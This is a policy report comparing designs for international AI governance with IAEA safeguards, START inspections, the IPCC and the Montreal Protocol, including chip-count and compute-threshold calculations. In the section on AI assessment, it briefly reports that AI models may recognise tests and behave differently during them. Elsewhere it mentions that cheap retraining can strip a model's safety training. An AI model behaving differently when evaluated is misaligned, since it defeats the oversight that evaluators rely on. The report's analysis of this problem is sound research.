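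The advisory body discussed an international AI agency but left it out of its seven recommendations, none of which provides for inspections or enforcement. The UN describes them as light mechanisms that would complement existing efforts and keep up with changes in AI. This is a reasonable argument for starting small, and the approach has had some success. According to the OECD (2025), the recommendations helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly later approved terms for the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. These were among the least threatening of the seven to national governments, so their approval is weak evidence that states would accept an inspectorate.

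The longest list of borrowed parts comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included people from the technology companies Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

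An appendix pairs 25 proposed mechanisms with precedents. The WTO appears in eleven pairs, the IAEA in five, and the IPCC and ICAO in three each. The WTO appears so often because the framework is concerned with inequality between countries. The framework borrows the WTO's special treatment for poorer members, technical assistance, provisions on technology transfer and system for settling disputes.

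Under the World Internet Conference's plan, a new platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate agendas, set standards and have some authority to oversee compliance. It would build on the UN's existing office for digital technology, and states could add binding obligations later through conventions. The plan is also unusually specific about how to link science and politics. The UN's scientific panel would help to identify and classify risks. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialist organisations would join them for risks to particular sectors, and government leaders would take up the most serious. The classification would not determine what anyone must do after these discussions.

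### The designs side by side

The table compares the five designs, with the main precedents in brackets. "Empty" means that a design provides no institution or procedure for that function.

| Design | Assessment | Standards | Verification | Enforcement | Benefit sharing | Coordination between the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremmer and Suleyman | Global scientific panel (IPCC) | Empty; partly defended, because they call three regimes a minimum and expect testing and licensing rules as well | Unnamed third party monitors chips and data centres (arms control) | Stability board removes dangerous models (Financial Stability Board) | Empty; not defended | Panel's reports inform negotiations; no other procedure |
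| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI (IPCC) | Governance Organization (ICAO, Financial Action Task Force) | Possibly the Governance Organization (IAEA, ICAO) | Limits on imports and on access to AI or compute (aviation) | Frontier AI Collaborative (Gavi, IAEA fuel bank) | Access to AI depends on following rules; some bodies could merge |
| Klein and Patrick | Permanent scientific body (IPCC, ozone panels) | Existing agencies and smaller clubs (Financial Action Task Force) | Self-reporting and peer review (UN human rights reviews) | Ratings and export controls (Financial Action Task Force, Nuclear Suppliers Group) | Partly conditional access (Global Fund, NPT) | Shared principles; no coordinator, which they defend as politically unrealistic |
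| UN AI Advisory Body | International scientific panel | Policy dialogue and standards exchange | Empty; defended only by the general case for light mechanisms | Empty; defended only by the general case for light mechanisms | Fund, skills network and data framework | AI office in the UN Secretariat |
| World Internet Conference | UN panel and tracking of new technology (IPCC, IAEA) | Regular review and mutual recognition (ICAO, shipping) | Compliance reviews and monitoring of frontier models (IAEA, WTO) | Damage to reputation, emergency halts and later treaty obligations (WTO, WHO) | Funds and technology transfer (WTO, World Bank) | UN platform aligns agendas; risk level determines who meets |

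Every design has an entry in the assessment column. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the designs came from a small circle of people discussing the same few institutions. Bremmer was a rapporteur for the UN's advisory body, as GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* notes. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at the laboratory that Suleyman had co-founded, thank Stewart Patrick, a co-author of the Carnegie paper, for his comments. A panel is also the easiest part to accept, since it can publish a report without anyone having to change a policy.

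Proposals for single institutions focus mainly on verification and enforcement, while combined designs often leave these functions vague, make them voluntary or omit them. One likely reason is that a whole system, especially one designed for the UN, has to keep many governments interested, and inspections are among the first things governments object to. Someone proposing a single body can choose the danger that seems most urgent and assume that governments will cooperate.

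Bremmer and Suleyman propose no scheme for sharing benefits, which is surprising because they warn that competition over AI will leave the global South behind. This omission may also weaken their other regimes, because poorer countries would have to help keep dangerous models from spreading and would get little in return, whereas the IAEA offers its members technical help. The UN proposal's lack of an inspectorate matters less for now because governments have not agreed on rules for inspectors to verify, but it would matter a great deal if they did.

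### Single bodies, planned divisions and accumulation

Unlike Gutierrez's proposal, none of the five designs is clearly a single new organisation. The World Internet Conference's comes closest. Its platform would begin by coordinating separate UN bodies under a planned division of labour. The oversight powers and conventions that might follow could turn it into a central authority, depending on whether bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union had to obey it. The framework leaves this open.

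Bremmer and Suleyman divide the work among regimes clearly enough, but leave out most of the steps for handing work from one to another. The regimes have different members and no agreed procedure for passing on a warning. The UN's advisory body also planned a division of labour, but based it on existing institutions, with an office to connect them. Whitfield's convention would plan the division more completely, because one treaty would create the bodies and define their roles.

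Klein and Patrick describe accumulation and try to improve it. Their approach requires the least initial agreement, since each body can form when enough countries want it, but it makes no one responsible for noticing when two bodies use different definitions. Ho and colleagues propose several possible bodies, and their proposal fits none of the three kinds until someone chooses among them. Merging several of the bodies would lead towards a single organisation, while keeping them separate under agreed rules would produce a division of labour.

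Adding institutions makes a combination harder to plan. Three institutions form three possible pairs, four form six, and the World Internet Conference's 25 mechanisms would form 300 if a separate body ran each one. Most pairs would never need to exchange anything, and one platform could run many of the mechanisms. But planners would still have to work out which exchanges mattered, and they couldn't learn this from any precedent, because the IAEA, the WTO and the IPCC did not develop as parts of one system.

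### What the labels conceal

Two designs can fill the same cell of the table with opposite policies, such as restricting or widening access to compute. Klein and Patrick describe a group of suppliers that might deny advanced chips to countries that do not meet its standards, as nuclear suppliers do with sensitive equipment. They worry that this would exclude China and give it a reason to undermine the controls. The World Internet Conference sees export controls as a cause of the fragmentation it wants to end. It treats computing power as a resource that countries should manage together and share fairly, with precedents in the WTO, ICAO and shipping. A government that took the compute rules from one design and the benefit sharing from the other would have to resolve this conflict first.

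The proposals also disagree about membership. Klein and Patrick accept that a small club may have to write the stricter rules, with others joining later. The World Internet Conference objects to rules made by "small cliques" and wants decisions to go through the UN. Bremmer and Suleyman would add companies as signatories, which in 2023 would have included Suleyman's own. Companies have no equivalent role in the IAEA or the IPCC. Choices about membership affect each design's chances at least as much as the choice of precedent does, and comparing AI with uranium or aircraft does not help with those choices.

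The precedents also lack some of the most important powers in these designs. As Klein and Patrick point out, the Financial Stability Board is an informal body that rests on a memorandum of understanding. It coordinates national authorities but does not give them orders, so it is no precedent for a board that could take an AI model off the internet. The World Internet Conference wants emergency procedures for halting the release of AI models, suspending risky experiments and freezing financial flows, and cites the WHO's emergency committees as its precedent. Those committees advise the WHO's director-general and cannot halt or freeze anything. Both precedents show how officials might meet and share information in a crisis, but governments would have to create the power to act and persuade one another to accept it.

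## What does nuclear-style control need in order to work on computing power?

Most steps in an IAEA inspection have a plausible equivalent for AI chips, and chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium. But inspectors can't tell from a count of chips how the owner uses them, and AI lacks several of the political conditions that support nuclear safeguards. Iraq and Iran have also exposed weaknesses in the nuclear system that have little to do with the differences between the two technologies.

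### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards begin with a declaration by the state. The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025. Under the usual kind of agreement, a state keeps national accounts of its nuclear material and tells the agency how much it has, in what form and where. It also describes the layout of each nuclear facility. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the state should send the first details of a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the plans to choose where to measure, and they visit the site to confirm that the building matches the plans.

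The basic method of verification is accountancy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel rods and containers of uranium powder, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records.

The IAEA decides how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb may need less. The US Department of Energy, for instance, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often,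 and its members would have to pay for the extra visits.

The agency also sets itself deadlines for detection, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. Even if the agency met the one-month deadline, it could be too late, because it estimates that a well-prepared state could convert plutonium metal into components in seven to ten days.

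Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Together they preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. According to Georgia Tech, once somebody breaks the seals or removes the cameras, the chain of verification ends, along with confidence about what is happening at the facility.

Inspections are rarely a surprise. The standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine visits and a week for others (Nuclear Policy 101, 2025). If the results contain discrepancies, the agency's staff report them to the Board of Governors, which decides whether the country has broken its obligations and refers any breach to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, explains that only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise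 military action.

### Equivalent steps for chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, partly inspired by nuclear control, for preventing dangerously large training runs. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. A global registry would track advanced chips from the factory to the owner, and sellers would check who their customers were. The chips themselves could cap the number of operations or limit how many chips work together. The table matches these and a few other measures to the steps of nuclear safeguards.

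| Nuclear safeguards | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of material | Registry of advanced chips, with owner and location | Many chips are already in use |
| Description of facilities | Declaration of data centres, with their networks and power supply | Military and commercial secrets |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Needs regular revision as training becomes cheaper |
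| Accountancy | Count of chips and records of their use | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof hardware and limits built into chips | Much of it is not ready |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres and checks of their records | An operator can stop a run before inspectors arrive |
| Supplier controls | Export licences and customer checks | Smuggling and new suppliers |
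| Board's finding and referral | None yet | No treaty gives any body this job |

Cheating on chip controls might also resemble cheating on nuclear controls. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for an inspection. A company could likewise fill its racks with broken chips, or bring in chips from another data centre the day before a visit. Inspectors would therefore have to test some chips as well as read their serial numbers.

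Concerns about secrecy are likely to hinder inspections more at data centres than at nuclear plants. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. A data centre may hold a frontier model worth billions of dollars, which an inspector with a storage device could in principle steal.

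### How many chips does a large training run need?

Suppose a treaty restricted training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, might deliver 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its maximum. A run at that threshold would take one chip 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips.

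Newer chips reduce the number. Nvidia's B200 is a little more than twice as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, and training with less precise, 8-bit numbers roughly doubles its speed again. The table assumes that each chip runs at about 40% of its maximum speed.

| Chip and arithmetic | Useful operations per second | Chip-days for 10²⁶ operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for 10²⁵ operations in 100 days |
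|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4×10¹⁴ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| B200, 16-bit | 9×10¹⁴ | 1.3 million | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8×10¹⁵ | 640,000 | 6,400 | 640 |

An inspector at a site of this size could check the chips' serial numbers and the buildings' unusually high use of power and cooling. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 29,000 of them would need about 40 megawatts. That much demand is hard to hide from an electricity company, but easier to hide from a foreign government if the company cooperates.

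Missing chips would be easy to detect. When the IAEA wants high assurance, it designs its samples to give a 90% chance of detecting a significant loss. If an operator had secretly removed 29,000 chips from a data centre that should hold 100,000, each randomly chosen position would have a 29% chance of being empty. An inspector who checked seven positions would have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.71⁷) of finding at least one gap. If the operator had taken the same number from sites that should hold 2.9 million chips in total, 1% would be missing, and inspectors would still need only about 230 checks for the same 90% chance.

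Finding out what the chips have been doing is much harder. Counting them would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the chips stay in their racks, whereas uranium used in a bomb is missing from the store. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, all present and correctly declared, could complete the run in 29 days, or in 13 days with B200s. A monthly inspection, the IAEA's standard for its most sensitive material, could come too late.

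Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to limit a cluster's speed, for example to 10²⁰ operations a second, and proposals to limit the total operations used in training. Speed is easier to inspect because it depends mainly on how many chips of each type are connected. However, 29,000 H100s have a combined maximum speed of 2.9×10¹⁹ operations a second, less than a third of that limit, and could still perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A limit on total operations would cover this run, but inspectors would need a reliable record of it.

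In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to record what chips are used to train. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a detailed account of the training run, and inspectors would later repeat short parts of the run to check whether they produced the same fingerprints. Tracking the supply of chips would make it harder to train a model on chips outside the system.

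In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommended chips that can attest to what they are running, under an institution with a role like the IAEA's. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would complicate the transition. Chips without the feature will remain useful for years, so an inspectorate starting today would need other methods for those chips, such as cameras, power meters and people on site.

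### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, safeguards mainly covered what a state chose to declare. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. Inspectors visited them twice a year, but these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with far greater powers discovered what Iraq had been doing elsewhere. A map in Zahradnik (2011), *The IAEA and its Safeguards System*, shows secret work at Tuwaitha on several uranium enrichment methods, reprocessing used fuel and weapon design. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, later wrote that the discovery of undetected enrichment "shook the world", according to the British Iraq Inquiry.

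In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site at short notice, sometimes only two hours. States must also report on research that involves no nuclear material and on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. However, each state can decide whether to accept the protocol, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, and Iran does not apply it.

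A chip registry could repeat the mistake of checking only what has been declared. Inspectors might confirm that every registered chip was in place and still miss an unregistered data centre nearby. To find one, they would need information from outside the declaration, such as factory output, export records, satellite images and electricity use. An AI treaty would need to grant these powers from the beginning. Governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which expanded nuclear inspectors' powers, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

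An inspectorate with strong powers may still need informants. Wasil and colleagues point out that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme. Engineers who notice an undeclared training run might be as valuable to an AI inspectorate as any device on a chip, if they can report it safely.

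### What happened in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors later returned and visited many of the undamaged sites, according to a statement by the IAEA (2025), but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones.

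Another war began in February 2026. That September, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported that the IAEA had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in mid-September, but in November they still had no access to the bombed sites.

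The IAEA estimates that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That stockpile would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In November the Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

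Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA's Board took 15 months to refer its original finding on Iran to the UN Security Council. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the IAEA's Statute required the referral, but that the Board had postponed it to give Iran more chances to cooperate (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The resolution passed in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran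 to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Security Council met in October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Better measuring equipment would not have solved these problems. The IAEA knew what it wanted to inspect and how, but it had no access, and the Security Council was divided. Safeguards did at least let other governments know at once that nobody was checking the uranium, because the agency treats a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible sign of cheating.

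A similar interruption could do more lasting damage with AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium when they return, if it still exists. But in a year and a half, 29,000 unmonitored H100s could complete five runs of 10²⁶ operations, one after another. Their owner could then copy the resulting models and hide them anywhere.

Iran's stated reasons for refusing also matter for AI. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, and expressed concern about the confidentiality of the agency's work. A complete list of data centres would likewise be useful to anyone planning to bomb them. This is a problem for proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which count on rivals being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure, because a government that fears such an attack has a reason to leave its most important data centre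 off the list.

### Is there an AI equivalent of uranium?

Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce material that inspectors can measure. Horowitz doubts that AI has an equivalent, but accepts that chips come closest and that a few companies dominate their production. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Chinese companies may catch up, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer or weaker chips. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot prevent it.

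Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make the main case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular customers, regulators can measure computing power, and few companies make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but two developers cannot use the same chip at full speed at the same time.

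In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. Governments would first need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, so they could quickly close its gaps once they had the political will.

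The two sides partly agree. Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues' own warning that people will try to evade controls by smuggling chips, using uncontrolled ones or renting computing power. Horowitz accepts that controls can delay the spread of advanced AI. They disagree mainly about how useful that delay is. If the goal is to keep advanced AI away from other countries permanently, as the nuclear regime tries to do with weapons, Horowitz has the better argument. But an inspectorate that only needs to notice the largest training runs can work for as long as those runs require thousands of specialised chips.

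One smuggling case suggests how much evasion such a system could tolerate. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that, by Gomes's account, had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. They would need a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than two months to perform 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Smuggling on this scale would undermine the lower threshold much more than the higher one, and several such networks supplying one customer would threaten both.

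Chip controls would also miss the cheap retraining that can remove a model's restrictions. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Uranium poses no comparable problem, since nobody can turn a legally purchased fuel rod into a bomb so cheaply.

### Suppliers, bargains and superpowers

The second condition, a small number of suppliers, still holds for the most advanced chips, but the suppliers' governments also have to agree on what they want. In December 2025, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. That decision tied access to payment rather than to inspections.

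Agreement can take longer when more governments are involved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. A smaller group could update its rules for chips more quickly, but other countries would have less reason to see those rules as fair.

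The third condition is that countries get access to technology in return for restraint, as in the NPT. Export controls supported that bargain because suppliers could offer reactors and fuel to countries that accepted safeguards. US chip controls have included no such offer, so China could not have escaped them by admitting inspectors to its data centres.

A comparable exchange is possible in principle. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit other countries' access to essential inputs. The bargain would appeal to a country with few chips of its own, but less to China, which has its own chip industry and may expect to need foreign suppliers less each year.

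Agreement between the superpowers is the weakest of the four conditions. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, which gave both an interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. They expect no similar deal on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. No treaty commits the United States and China to limit their largest training runs.

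If the two governments did want a deal, they might not need a global agency at first. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement between them could cover about 90% of that performance, though chips in other countries might soon become more important.

The START treaties, under which the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals, may be a better model for controlling computing power than the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues explain that each side inspected the other directly. Under the first treaty, inspectors also stayed around the clock at certain facilities and could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile or another restricted item. Similar teams at the few factories that make advanced chips could count new ones before they are sold and become hard to trace.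 Many of those factories are in Taiwan, however, which China claims, so deciding who could send inspectors there would be a diplomatic problem.

Direct inspection also lasts only as long as both sides want it. Russia stopped US inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments promised to keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but they could no longer send inspectors to check each other's compliance.

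## What does IPCC-style assessment need in order to work on AI?

Scientific assessment is the only part of the nuclear, climate and aviation precedents that AI governance already has. Experts regularly review the evidence on AI for the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both work much faster than the IPCC. But AI companies hold much of the evidence these experts need, and no government or international body has to act on the experts' findings.

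### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments control the beginning and end of an IPCC assessment, and scientists do most of the work in between. Under the latest IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them, aiming for a range of views and at least one author from a developing country.

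IPCC authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed work, and can use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. Where scientists disagree, the authors must describe each view with significant support. They also use standard terms for uncertainty. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and at least six unless the governments decide otherwise. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

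Finally, government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend to make sure that any change agrees with the full report (IPCC, 2024). The delegates accept the full report without debating each sentence. An entire cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

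A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily disown it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of global warming. At the UN climate talks two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. That dispute over wording did not change the approved findings. A government can still leave the IPCC, as the United States said it would in January 2026, but that is a bigger step than ignoring a report by independent experts.

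Governments can also use the approval session to soften the text. In March 2023 delegates spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, notes that governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before a session starts. Such short notice probably favours countries that can send a large delegation.

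Governments' control over the IPCC's schedule has caused longer delays than their control over its wording. The second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of countries' collective progress on climate change, should finish at a summit in late 2028. Many governments want all three parts of the next IPCC assessment published by then. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in calling for the parts on impacts and on limiting climate change to be published after the stocktake. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on dates.

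The meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would deliver all three parts by October 2028, and the other two would delay at least one part until 2029. Even the faster two would deliver only the physical science part before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. They would also give the authors, whom the IPCC selected in August 2025, little more than three years to finish all three parts.

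On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but postponed a decision on the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief (2026), *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". The dispute has lasted nearly three years (Varadhan (2026), *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). An AI panel with the same rules could take as long to agree on when to publish.

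### What climate scientists have and AI assessors lack

The IPCC can draw on a large public literature, most of it by researchers at universities and public institutes. In AI, private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel reports that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. The IPCC's rule on unpublished material would prevent an AI assessment from using a company's private test results unless the company showed them to the reviewers. If the assessment relaxed that rule, readers would have to trust the company's own account of its results.

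Climate scientists can also check one another's observations. Several groups calculate the average global temperature independently, and measuring a glacier doesn't change how fast it melts. The UN panel warns that AI models, by contrast, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A model's training data may also have included the answers. Anyone can repeat a test on a model that its developer has released for download, but outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. The developer may also have replaced the closed model by the time they try.

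The IPCC's long cycle is tolerable because the climate changes slowly. The world warms by roughly 0.15°C in six and a half years, so most findings from the start of a cycle still hold at the end. The UN's AI panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, six and a half years would bring about 11 doublings, making the tasks about 2,000 times longer. Even if reports were annual, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between editions. Nobody knows whether the trend will last for six and a half years. Some subjects, such as which companies make advanced chips, change slowly enough for a longer cycle.

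The IPCC's reports also go to negotiators who are already working on the problem under a treaty, the UN climate convention, while AI has no comparable treaty. The parties to the convention can request a report on a particular question, as they did for 1.5°C of warming. They do not have to follow the science, but they have a meeting where they can discuss it and commitments they can revise.

### Panels that report to governments with power to act

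The 1987 Montreal Protocol connects science to decisions more directly. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty requires its parties to reconsider these limits at least every four years based on the latest evidence, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. Three panels now cover the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Governments don't approve the panels' reports line by line.

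Governments can respond by tightening the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. The new limits normally take effect six months after official notification, and no parliament has to ratify them. In 1987 developed countries agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments decided that developed countries should stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. To add a new chemical, governments need an amendment that countries ratify individually.

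This arrangement lets governments argue about policy without first agreeing on a summary of the science. They exercise control later, when they vote on the limits. The climate process requires consensus twice, first among governments on the IPCC's text and again among negotiators before they can act on it, so a reluctant government has two chances to slow the process.

The ozone system relies heavily on open measurement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using air samples from Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's members took up the matter, China tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. AI has no equivalent of these air samples. If a company's unreleased model turns out to be dangerous, outsiders may learn about it only from the company or an employee.

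The ozone problem was also easier in other ways. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The protocol's technology panel includes many experts from industry, who know which substitutes work. AI companies have equally useful knowledge, but a limit on their most capable models would leave them without an obvious replacement to sell. The Montreal Protocol's success therefore doesn't show by itself how much a similar link between science and decisions would achieve for AI.

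### The two AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 countries agreed to support a shared review of the evidence on frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. According to the UK government, neither governments nor companies influenced the content, although companies and civil society groups could comment on drafts. Countries nominate advisers, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over the text (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

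Within a year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded that even an annual report was too slow, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* they introduced shorter "Key Updates" to appear between editions. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. It found that the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, but that how well the frameworks worked in practice was still uncertain (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The next full edition appeared in February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), shortly before a summit in India.

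The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025, as the UN's advisory body had recommended. The Assembly appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations (2026)). The members first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. This took about three months, whereas the IPCC's two main review rounds alone would take at least 14 weeks.

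| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military uses |
| Members | More than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 experts with three-year terms, serving in a personal capacity; Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs |
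| Timetable | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| Access to unreleased models | No right of access | No right of access |
| Latest output | Second full edition, February 2026 | First thematic brief, September 2026 |
| Who must respond | Nobody; the report informs AI summits | Nobody; the panel presents its report to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

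The lack of access is a larger handicap than the short deadlines. Both groups review existing evidence, and neither can force a company to hand over a model or its test results. Four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They may know more about unreleased models than the panel's other members do, but presumably cannot share what their employers keep confidential.

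The two assessments also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. This should help them avoid needless contradictions, but it also means governments should not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

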